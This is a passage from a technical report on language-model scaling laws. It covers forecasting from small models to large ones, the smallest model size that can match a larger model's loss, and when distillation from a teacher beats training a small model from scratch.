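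Choshen and colleagues found that laws fitted to models close in size to the target generally predicted it better, but the effect was "neither strong nor monotonic". In three families, including GPT-3 and Gopher, the four smallest models were enough to predict the target to within 10%. In Pythia, a family of open research models, the smallest models were useless, but somewhat larger ones could predict a model 34 times their size. A single unusual training run sometimes made predictions worse than a long extrapolation did, so they recommend fitting to at least five models, even if they are small.

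The gap in size between the small and large models mattered more when the researchers had only one small size and borrowed the constants for model size from another family. From checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter version to within 1%. For OPT, a family of Meta models, the error in predicting the 175-billion-parameter version fell from 37% with an 8.7-billion-parameter model to 25% with 13 billion parameters and 15% with 30 billion.

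These results don't favor reading scaling laws in either direction. Choshen and colleagues only tested predictions of larger models, but there is no obvious reason why a difference in size should matter less when predicting smaller ones. Someone who wants to know what a good 8-billion-parameter model can do will probably learn more from other models of about that size than from a frontier model a hundred times larger.

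Reading scaling laws from large models down to small distilled ones also means applying them across model families. Choshen and colleagues found that the constants in the formula often differed greatly between families. A student trained on a teacher's outputs belongs to a different family from a model of the same size trained on web pages, so the most useful evidence about it would come from other students of similar size with similar teachers.

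### From loss to abilities

Particular abilities are harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. For scaling laws to work well on a task, its score must follow a simple curve as loss falls. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this condition. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to extrapolate, or showed too little trend.

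The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a comparison between two training data sets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better than C4 when researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on computer code. How researchers set up a test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details.

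The 39% figure comes from one set of mostly small models, so it is not a general estimate of the share of abilities that are predictable. Some tasks may have looked trendless because the models were too weak or too similar. For example, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only when the models covered a wider range of losses. The authors also say that better methods may fix some of the problems, and later work has found two ways to improve forecasts.

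One approach is to make hard tests easier in steps. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gave small models hints on problems they could not solve alone, and fitted a single law to accuracy across model scales and hint levels. Setting the hint level to zero then gives a forecast for the original test. In one case, a standard law fitted without hints predicted a score 13 percentage points too low, and the error was still 12 points when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

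The other approach is to drop the fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. This method uses more information than a forecaster has before training starts.

Chance also explains some of the sudden jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many models trained from different random starting points to add numbers, then tested on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. With only one model per size, a researcher could see a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on luck.

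*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, trained from ten starting points at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier tokens to draw on for the task. Earlier work that the paper builds on reported that larger models succeed more often.

This randomness supports part of the downward reading. If two of ten small models learn a task and eight fail after the same training, size alone cannot explain the failures. A forecaster who happened to train one of the eight would wrongly conclude that the task needs a bigger model. A large teacher might make success more reliable, but so might training several small models and keeping the best.

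### Predicting one ability from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They gathered scores for these models, including 77 base models from 21 families, on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The scores were so closely correlated that three combined measures accounted for about 97% of the variation among the base models. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

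Their method links compute to a difficult task in two steps:

S = θ log C + ν

logit(score) = β·S + α

S is the set of combined measures. The score follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 as the measures rise, and the logit function turns that curve into a straight line. In the first equation, θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. In the second, β and α depend on the task but not on the family.

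Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and tested it on 30 models trained with more. It predicted several abilities that earlier researchers thought emerged too suddenly to forecast, and was much more accurate than predictions from training compute alone. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were still accurate. In a separate test, the method predicted from weaker models' results how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

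These results are strong, but narrower in scope than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. Predicting a model's score on a hard task requires its scores on the easier ones, which aren't available before the model is trained. The first equation can estimate those scores from compute, but only within a model family whose training recipe stays the same.

The second equation doesn't include the number of parameters, so it predicts that a small model with high scores on the common tests will also do well on harder tasks. That prediction should hold if the scores reflect general ability. However, Ruan and colleagues did not account for test questions that had leaked into training data, which would make a model look stronger than it is.

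In this study, Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by other models, were far more capable for their training compute than the rest. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage because it leaves out the compute used to write that text. Phi models also began to benefit from writing out their reasoning at less training compute than other families, but the benefit then grew more slowly as compute increased. A forecaster who had fitted a scaling law only to models trained on ordinary web text would have misjudged them in both respects.

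### Methods that look modest on small models

Forecasts from small models to large ones usually assume that the training method stays the same. Researchers also use small models to decide which new methods to adopt, but a method can help much more at one scale than at another.

Suppose an old method needs C operations to reach some loss and a new one needs C/f(C). If f(C) is 2 at every scale, a small experiment is enough to measure it. If f(C) grows with compute, the same experiment understates the method's benefit for a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to measure f(C) for some of the main advances in language modeling. An earlier study had estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

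The researchers started by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most had saved less than a factor of 2. The improvements and the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, together saved a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate savings would give, because some of the improvements overlap.

Next they compared LSTMs and transformers across a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, implies that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Moving from the 2020 law to the Chinchilla law contributes a further factor of 3.7, and changes that help equally at all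 scales contribute another factor of 2.6. The estimated total is about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale.

The move from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to the Chinchilla law shows how small experiments can mislead. Following the earlier law wasted little compute at the scales Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and the waste became large only as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who test new ideas only on small models would discard those methods.

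The large factors are extrapolated from very small models. The biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would take about 10^17 operations to train, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates over a factor of roughly 130,000 in compute. Lourie and colleagues found that limited tuning can hide a scaling law at these sizes. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap between the designs or change how it grows. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the progress if the difference between the designs' scaling exponents were 25% larger or smaller than measured. The exact factors are much less certain than that general pattern.

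*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the pattern but suggests another reason for it. Compute budgets were growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If budgets had stayed small, they might have found more methods that help small models. If this explanation is right, the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale partly reflects researchers' focus on large scale, and small-scale progress could speed up now that companies want models that are cheap to run.

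Gundlach and colleagues also left out new training data and distillation, the main tools of the downward reading. They measured how much small models gained from better designs and training methods, without help from larger models.

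## How small can a model be and still match a larger one's loss?

Researchers mostly use the Chinchilla formula to predict the loss of large models from small ones, but it also gives the size of the smallest model that could match a large one. A small model can make up for its size by training on more tokens, but with the re-fitted constants, it must be at least about one-seventh the size of the compute-optimal model it is matching.

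### The loss floor

As the number of training tokens grows, the data penalty B/D^β shrinks towards zero, and the loss approaches

E + A/N^α

A model of N parameters has a loss floor. Training on more text of the same kind brings its loss closer to that floor but never below it, and smaller models have higher floors. A small model can therefore match a large one only if the small model's floor is lower than the large model's loss.

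Suppose the large model has N parameters and is compute-optimal. Its penalties then satisfy αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so its data penalty is α/β times its size penalty. Its loss is

L = E + (1 + α/β) · A/N^α

A smaller model with n parameters and unlimited data approaches a loss of E + A/n^α. When the two losses are equal, E and A cancel, which leaves

N/n = (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

This ratio is the most a model can shrink and still reach the same loss. It depends only on the two exponents, so it is the same for models with 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

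When α and β are equal, half of the compute-optimal model's loss above E comes from its limited size and half from its limited data. A model with unlimited data has no loss from the second source, so its loss from limited size can be twice as large and still match the compute-optimal model's loss. Loss from limited size rises slowly as a model shrinks, so doubling it allows a much smaller model.

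Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the exponents as α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The ratio α/β is 0.951, so (1 + α/β)^(1/α) = 1.951^(1/0.3478), or about 6.8.

### Matching Chinchilla with fewer parameters

Chinchilla's size and data penalties add up to 0.157. A model with 20 billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.126, so its data penalty can be at most 0.031 if it is to match Chinchilla's loss. Solving B/D^β = 0.031 for D gives about 16 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model on that many tokens takes about 3.3 times Chinchilla's training compute.

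| Parameters | Size penalty | Data penalty that matches Chinchilla's loss | Training tokens | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
| 35 billion | 0.104 | 0.053 | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 |
| 20 billion | 0.126 | 0.031 | 16 trillion | 3.3 |
| 15 billion | 0.139 | 0.017 | 76 trillion | 12 |
| 12 billion | 0.150 | 0.006 | 1,300 trillion | 160 |
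| 10.7 billion | 0.157 | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |

A model half Chinchilla's size can match its loss with only 30% more training compute, and it takes half as much compute to run. A 20-billion-parameter model would need slightly more text than Meta used for Llama 3 405B, and a 15-billion-parameter model would need about five times as much. On this formula, no model below about 10.7 billion parameters can match Chinchilla. That minimum is 6.5 times smaller than Chinchilla, rather than the 6.8 times that would apply to a compute-optimal model, because Chinchilla trained on slightly more data than is optimal for its compute under these constants.

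The blog Educating Silicon published a similar table after the correction to the constants. It gives 15 times the compute for a model at one-fifth of the optimal size, while the unrounded exponents give 14. Rounding matters much more closer to the limit. At 15% of the optimal size, the blog's figure is almost 600,000 times the compute, but the unrounded exponents give about 10,000. The correction also raises the compute needed at de Vries's practical minimum, 30% of the optimal size, from twice to about 2.6 times that of the optimal model.

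How far a large model can shrink also depends on how it was trained. It can shrink by a factor of up to (1 + R)^(1/α), where R is the data penalty divided by the size penalty. Gopher was trained on too little data for its 280 billion parameters, so its R is 2.6, and a model 41 times smaller, with 6.9 billion parameters, could in principle match its loss. A model with 20 billion parameters could match it using 3.1 trillion tokens and 27% less compute than Gopher. A model with Llama 3 8B's size and token count could shrink by a factor of only 1.6.

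Comparisons with older models can therefore exaggerate how much small models have improved. If a new small model matches a large but undertrained one, ordinary training on more text may be enough to explain the result.

### How reliable is the limit?

Moving either exponent by one standard error gives limits between 6.3 and 7.4. Other published fits give a much wider range. DeepMind's original constants put the limit at 10.1 and the smallest model that could match Chinchilla at 3.9 billion parameters. But those constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the ratio of 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and with the results of DeepMind's other two methods. The re-fitted constants are therefore the better choice.

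Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. A fit to only the runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter gives a limit of about 400, while a fit to all the runs gives about 22. These figures are rough because the published exponents have only two decimal places. The drop still suggests that fits to runs of ordinary length overestimate how much extra data can help a small model, as Sardana and colleagues also concluded.

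The loss of their 150-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and they found no evidence of a minimum size for matching a larger model. However, the formula predicts a slow, continuing fall at that point even with a loss floor. With the re-fitted Chinchilla constants, a model trained on that many tokens (1.5 trillion) still has a data penalty of 0.073, and each doubling of the data removes 22% of the remaining penalty.

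A different formula changes the limit too. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the additive formula makes its largest errors when model size and data are badly out of balance, which is the situation of a heavily overtrained small model. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a power:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The exponent k applies to both models, so it cancels and leaves the expression for the greatest shrinkage unchanged. The fitted values of α and β do change. The table shows the limits for two sets of training runs, Farseer and SK-Grid, alongside the other fits.

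| Fit | α | β | Greatest shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla data | 0.348 | 0.366 | 6.8 |
| DeepMind's original constants | 0.339 | 0.285 | 10.1 |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 22 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 16 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, with k | 0.32 | 0.39 | 6.5 |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid, additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.8 |
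| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid, with k | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.9 |

On both sets of runs, the formula with k predicted longer training more accurately and implied a lower limit. On Farseer, for example, its average error on runs with more data than those in the fit was 0.88%, compared with 1.98% for the additive formula. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was closer to 1 and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

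Videau and colleagues warn that none of their runs came close to the point where loss levels off. The measurements therefore cannot distinguish a constant E from a penalty that falls very slowly.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed for a given loss differed between fits by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. They tested extrapolation to larger models, but estimating the loss floor requires extrapolating even further, to unlimited data.

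The advice on how to split compute between parameters and tokens is more certain, because developers can check it with runs of ordinary length. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirmed it after perturbing the original analysis in several ways. The existence of a limit is also more certain than its value, since all of these fits imply a limit, but a figure of 6.8 describes only one data set and one way of training.

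A real model may also stop improving before it gets near its floor. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes a 14-million-parameter Pythia model whose loss rose near the end of very long training. An OLMo model of the same nominal size did not get worse under the same conditions, so small size alone cannot be the cause.

### Going below the limit

Shrinking the model further at the same loss requires changing something the formula holds fixed. A developer could use better data, a better network design, a better training method or perhaps a teacher model. A small model could also match the large one on a benchmark without matching its loss.

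Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher than Chinchilla on MMLU. Under the re-fitted constants, the lowest loss a model of its size can reach on Chinchilla's kind of text is 1.99, which is higher than Chinchilla's loss. Under DeepMind's original constants, a model of this size could eventually match Chinchilla's loss, but it would need more than 15 trillion tokens. Under either set of constants, training on more text of the same kind cannot explain Llama 3 8B's MMLU score.

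Loss is still a good guide to capability when the data stays the same. Sardana and colleagues tested their models on knowledge, common sense, reading, language and symbolic problems, and the average score followed loss closely.

### Why more data cannot fully replace size

The floor in the formula comes from fitting a curve, which does not explain why a small model would be unable to catch up. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism and separates the part of a small model's disadvantage that more data can remove from the part that only more parameters can remove.

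The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.157 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 0.183 higher than Chinchilla's. Unlimited data would remove 0.166 of that gap, but closing the remaining 0.017 would require a larger model.

Some of the paper's arithmetic is doubtful. It gives 0.46 and 0.51 as the Chinchilla exponents, but these are not the loss exponents from the original fit. It also argues that loss falls faster with size under unlimited data than under compute-optimal training, but in the additive formula, the loss above E falls at the same rate in both cases. The distinction still holds, because the formula implies a loss floor either way.

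#### Competition between common and rare tasks

Huang and colleagues first trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some common and some rare. Each network passed its input through a layer of N units, and the researchers used N as the measure of its size. They chose tasks that the networks could have learned individually, so any failure had to come from learning them together.

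Each task depended on several features of the input. The researchers proved that the best network with N units keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature in that task

A small model therefore leaves out features needed for rare tasks and for complex tasks, whose signal is spread over many weak features. The remaining loss is the total utility of the features that did not fit. If the ranked utilities follow a power law, this total also falls roughly as a power law in N, the same form as the size penalty A/N^α.

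The researchers extended training from 100,000 steps to 1 million, but a network's loss on tasks beyond its capacity stayed close to what it would get by always guessing the average answer.

Each training step adjusts the network's parameters to fit the current examples, and common tasks keep changing those parameters until the network has learned the tasks well. A small network never reaches that point, so common examples overwrite the little it learns from a rare example before the next rare one arrives. Once a large network has learned the common tasks, they change its parameters less, and what it learns from rare examples can accumulate.

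The paper works this out for a single unit shared by two tasks. Suppose the unit points almost in the direction the common task requires, but tilts slightly towards the direction the rare task requires. Each common example multiplies the tilt by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, so about e^(−2ηG) of the tilt remains after G common examples. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 common examples between rare ones, about 14% of the tilt remains when the next rare example arrives.

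#### A test that isolates forgetting

If forgetting is the problem, the spacing of rare examples should matter even when their total number stays the same. Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a number of steps, then put all the missing examples into one batch. Longer gaps reduced what networks of every size had learned by the end, but much more so in small ones. Small networks briefly learned the task after each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while larger ones retained enough to keep improving.

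Bunching the examples also means fewer updates on the rare task, which could reduce learning by itself. But that would not explain why the small networks lost between batches what they had learned.

#### Planted tasks in language models

The team then trained OLMo language models with nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted two artificial tasks. For each task, they chose 100 arbitrary tokens and assigned each one a number from 0 to 99. The models never saw these numbers. Each example had two of the tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer showed whether the first token's number was smaller than the second's. In the modular addition task, the answer was the token for the sum of the two numbers, wrapping around to 0 after 99.

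Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half for testing, so a model that had only memorized its training examples would do badly on the test. The planted examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned both comparison and modular addition when examples appeared less often in training. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of different sizes had about the same loss on comparison once they had the same loss on general text, so size only made learning more efficient. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on comparison one after another, while the larger ones kept improving. On modular addition, only the larger models learned to apply the rule to new pairs, and only when the task was frequent enough.

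Here too, wide gaps between examples led to a higher loss on the task. The team planted the same total number of comparison examples either in every batch or in clusters up to 100 batches apart. They also measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve performance on the task. The 1-billion-parameter model had almost no overlap. In the 20-million-parameter model, the overlap was larger and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons used for the task.

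This is good evidence that interference affects real language models, but weaker evidence for a permanent limit. The simple networks were trained the longest relative to the standard run, and the largest OLMo model saw at most about 45 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues say they did not study overtrained language models, and that interference is only one of several reasons why size helps. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* mentions another explanation, from a team at MIT, about how networks pack more concepts into their internal representations than those representations have dimensions.

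### Could a different data mix lift the limit?

A task's utility depends on how often it appears, so a developer can help a small model learn a rare task by adding more examples of it. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than training a larger model.

In their simple networks, though, only a fixed number of features fit, so every added feature displaces another. A network that already holds the most useful features for the original mixture will do worse on it once the mixture changes. A different mixture can therefore raise the limit on a chosen ability, but it doesn't lower the loss floor on the original text. This may suit a developer who cares more about mathematics or programming than about predicting every kind of web page.

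Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how much the training mix can affect what a model learns. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of the facts about 320,000 people when biographies made up 25% or less of its training text. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, learned almost nothing about them when biographies made up 30% of the text, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

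When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the smaller model learned almost nothing from them, even after the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens and it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. They found a similar threshold when they added examples of calculating the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to memorizing facts.

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to how a model allocates its limited capacity. A well-trained model uses each additional bit of capacity where it reduces the total loss most. However long training lasts, learning more about web text reduces the loss more than learning biographies does, unless the biographies' share of the data exceeds the threshold. The threshold is lower for larger models because they have already learned the patterns in web text that reduce the loss most.

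The team also found two ways to help small models memorize many more biographies while preserving their general abilities, without increasing the overall share of biographies in the training data. One is to remove some biographies at random so that the rest appear more often, although the model then cannot learn the removed ones. The other is to add shorter versions of the same facts, so that each fact appears more often in the same amount of text.

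These results also matter for reading scaling laws upward. A small model may learn almost nothing from a specialist source in a data mix that works for a large model, even though it could learn much more from a mix designed for its size. A forecaster who trains both models on the same mix may underestimate the small one and mistake a problem with the data for a limit caused by the model's size.

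## When does distillation beat training a small model from scratch?

A developer can try to improve a small model by changing its data mix, or by keeping the same text and adding a teacher. The evidence is fairly consistent that a good teacher lets a small model reach a given loss with much less text, and often with less compute if the teacher already exists. There is little evidence that a teacher lowers the loss the model would reach with unlimited text.

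### What a teacher adds to each token

Suppose the student has to predict the last word of the training sentence "She poured the tea into a mug", and only four words are possible. Ordinary training treats "mug" as correct and the other three words as equally wrong. In distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's probability for each word.

The student network gives each word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. A training step moves each word's score in proportion to its target probability minus the student's probability for it.

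| Next word | Student's probability | Target from the text | Push from the text | Target from the teacher | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 40% | 0% | −40 | 60% | +20 |
| mug | 20% | 100% | +80 | 25% | +5 |
| glass | 20% | 0% | −20 | 14% | −6 |
| carpet | 20% | 0% | −20 | 1% | −19 |

Training on the text lowers the probability of "cup", although it is the most likely word, and treats "glass" and "carpet" alike. Training on the teacher's predictions raises the probability of "cup", lowers that of "carpet", and hardly changes that of "glass".

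Ordinary training averages its pushes over many examples. If the teacher's probabilities are right, 60% of such sentences end in "cup", and each of those pushes the word's score up by 60. The other 40% each push it down by 40, so the average is +20, the same as the teacher's push. A perfect teacher therefore gives the same average signal as the text, but with less noise. A flawed teacher also reduces the noise, but it pushes the student towards slightly wrong probabilities, and more text does not correct them. On this argument, a teacher should help most when the student sees little text, and a mediocre one should make the student worse when text is plentiful.

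Less noise is only one proposed explanation. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, list others, including the information in the teacher's ranking of wrong answers, and note that researchers have not agreed on one.

### Probabilities, text and grades

To match probabilities, as in the example, the developer has to run the teacher on every training token or use outputs saved from an earlier run.

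A developer can train a small model on text the teacher wrote even without access to the teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek made its small R1 reasoning models this way. Each word is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the training signal is noisy again. But the developer can ask the teacher for text that is rare on the web, such as complete worked solutions.

With either method, the student is trained on text it did not generate. In use it continues its own text, and one mistake can lead to a context unlike any in the training text. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the answer and the teacher score every token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. For example, the score is ln(0.01/0.20), or −3.0, if the student generates "carpet", and ln(0.60/0.40), or +0.4, if it generates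 "cup". Training then makes tokens with high scores more likely.

### Apple's scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities for the next token, never from the actual next token. The team varied the size and data of the students for each of six fixed teachers, then the size and data of the teachers for each of four fixed students.

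The teacher's size and training data turned out to matter only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produced equally good students if their losses were the same. The team fitted this equation to 697 student losses:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

- **L_S** is the student's loss on real text after distillation.
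- **L_T** is the teacher's loss. A student with unlimited size and data would copy the teacher exactly and end up with this loss, so everything after L_T measures how far the student falls short of copying it.
- **(A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′** is the penalty for the student's finite size, N_S, and its finite number of distillation tokens, D_S. It has the same form as the penalty in the formula of Videau and colleagues.
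- **L̃_S** is the loss the same student would reach on the same number of tokens without a teacher. It comes from an ordinary scaling law that the team fitted to 73 other runs.
- **The square bracket** compares the teacher with the student. If the teacher is not much better than L̃_S, this factor is small and the student ends up close to the teacher. If the teacher is far better, the factor approaches 1 and the student falls further short. The constant d₁ sets where the change happens and f₁ how sharply.
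- **L_T^(−c₀)** widens the shortfall further as the teacher improves.

The equation's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, including when the team fitted it to weaker students and used it to predict the losses of stronger ones. But at a loss of 2.4, a 1% error is 0.024, as large as some of the benefits the equation predicts.

### When a teacher saves compute

The published constants give the losses below for a student with 198 million parameters, one of the sizes in the study. Because the constants are rounded, the last digit of each loss is uncertain.

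| Student's training tokens | No teacher | Teacher with a loss of 2.4 | Teacher with a loss of 2.2 | Teacher with a loss of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2.79 | 2.64 | 2.58 | 2.54 |
| 32 billion | 2.56 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 128 billion | 2.48 | 2.48 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| 512 billion | 2.44 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.45 |
| Unlimited | 2.38 | 2.43 | 2.38 | 2.41 |

When the student trains on 4 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, distillation from any of the three teachers helps a great deal. At 512 billion tokens, two of the teachers make the student slightly worse than training from scratch, and the third lowers its loss by only 0.02.

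Training on less text does not necessarily take less compute. The next table estimates the compute needed for the student trained on 4 billion tokens, using 6ND operations for training and 2N per token for running the teacher. It covers two teachers, one compute-optimal and the other about a tenth of its size and heavily overtrained. The team's ordinary scaling law predicts losses of about 2.0 and 2.2 for them, respectively.

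| | 7.75-billion-parameter teacher, 155 billion tokens | 770-million-parameter teacher, 512 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student's loss after 4 billion tokens | 2.54 | 2.58 |
| Tokens needed for that loss without a teacher | 43 billion | 25 billion |
| Compute for that ordinary training | 5.1 × 10^19 | 2.9 × 10^19 |
| Compute for training the student with the teacher | 0.5 × 10^19 | 0.5 × 10^19 |
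| Compute for running the teacher | 6.2 × 10^19 | 0.6 × 10^19 |
| Compute for training the teacher | 720 × 10^19 | 240 × 10^19 |

Distilling from the large teacher takes a tenth of the compute of ordinary training if somebody has already stored the teacher's outputs, but about 30% more than ordinary training if the developer has to run the teacher. Distilling from the small teacher takes less than 40% of the compute of ordinary training, even when the developer runs the teacher, but produces a slightly worse student. Training either teacher just for this one student would waste a huge amount of compute.

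Busbridge and colleagues searched for the best combination of teacher and student in each situation and reached these conclusions:

- **A teacher exists, or will serve many students.** Distillation gives a better student for the same compute, up to a limit. Beyond it, ordinary training catches up.
- **The developer wants one student and has no teacher.** Ordinary training gives a lower loss. At very large budgets the two methods become equal.
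- **The student is larger.** The limit rises with the student's size, because a larger model takes longer to approach its loss floor. A very small model with a large budget has the least to gain.
- **The developer has to run the teacher.** The teacher should be small and overtrained. If the outputs are stored and reused, so that only the teacher's training counts, it should be compute-optimal.

One passage in the paper reports that distillation needed about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training for a 500-million-parameter student, and about half for a 10-billion-parameter one. It gives both figures for the case in which the developer trains and runs a teacher for just one student. Elsewhere the paper says that ordinary training is always more efficient in that case, so the figures probably belong to a case in which the teacher already exists.

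### The capacity gap

In the first of the two tables, the teacher with a loss of 2.0 produces a worse student than the teacher with a loss of 2.2 once the student has trained on 128 billion tokens. This effect is called the capacity gap, and the team also measured it directly. Students improved as their teachers improved, up to a point, and then got worse as the teachers kept improving.

Busbridge and colleagues proved in a simple mathematical model that a better teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose the right answer is a sum of 16 building blocks, each with a weight of 1, and the square root of the sum of a model's squared weights may not exceed 2. A teacher with only the first four blocks can give each its correct weight, since √4 = 2. A teacher with all 16 has to cut every weight to 0.5 to stay within the limit, but it is still the better model overall. A student with only the first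 four blocks would copy weights of 0.5 from the larger teacher, which lowered them to make room for 12 blocks the student cannot represent. It could have copied the correct weights from the smaller teacher.

Training a teacher for longer can have the same effect as making it larger. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, with 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. Unlike the Apple students, this one learned from a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the actual next tokens. The table shows how much some of the teachers improved the student's average result on 15 benchmarks, compared with ordinary training.

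| Teacher's training tokens | 1.7-billion-parameter teacher | 3.8-billion-parameter teacher | 8-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 80 billion | 1.8% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 300 billion | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The largest teacher helped most when it had been trained on only 30 billion tokens. After 300 billion, it was the best of the 24 models but helped less than a teacher of the student's own size. Benchmark averages are noisy, and each teacher's result comes from the best of six mixtures, which can exaggerate small gains. However, loss on text from other sources showed a similar reversal, and so did the results with a single mixture chosen for all the measures.

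Like the Apple team, Lu and Liu found that when training relied mostly on the teacher, the teacher's loss alone predicted how much the student's loss improved on the kind of text it had trained on. But they disagree with the Apple team about other text and benchmarks, where the teacher's loss did not predict the improvement and some teachers with higher losses were better. Someone who cares about the student's abilities may therefore choose the wrong teacher if they rely on a scaling law for the student's loss.

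Very weak students can also learn the teacher's mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) describes students of different widths trained on a small collection of Shakespeare's text. The narrowest ones agreed with the teacher's wrong predictions at least about as much as with its right ones. The experiment is tiny, so it illustrates the risk but gives little evidence of how common the problem is in larger models.

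A stronger frontier model is not always a better teacher for a small student, so progress at the frontier may not directly improve small models. This capacity gap limits the case for reading scaling laws from large models down to small ones, but it doesn't refute it, because a developer can use a weaker teacher or train a model of intermediate size and distill from that.

### How a student can beat its teacher

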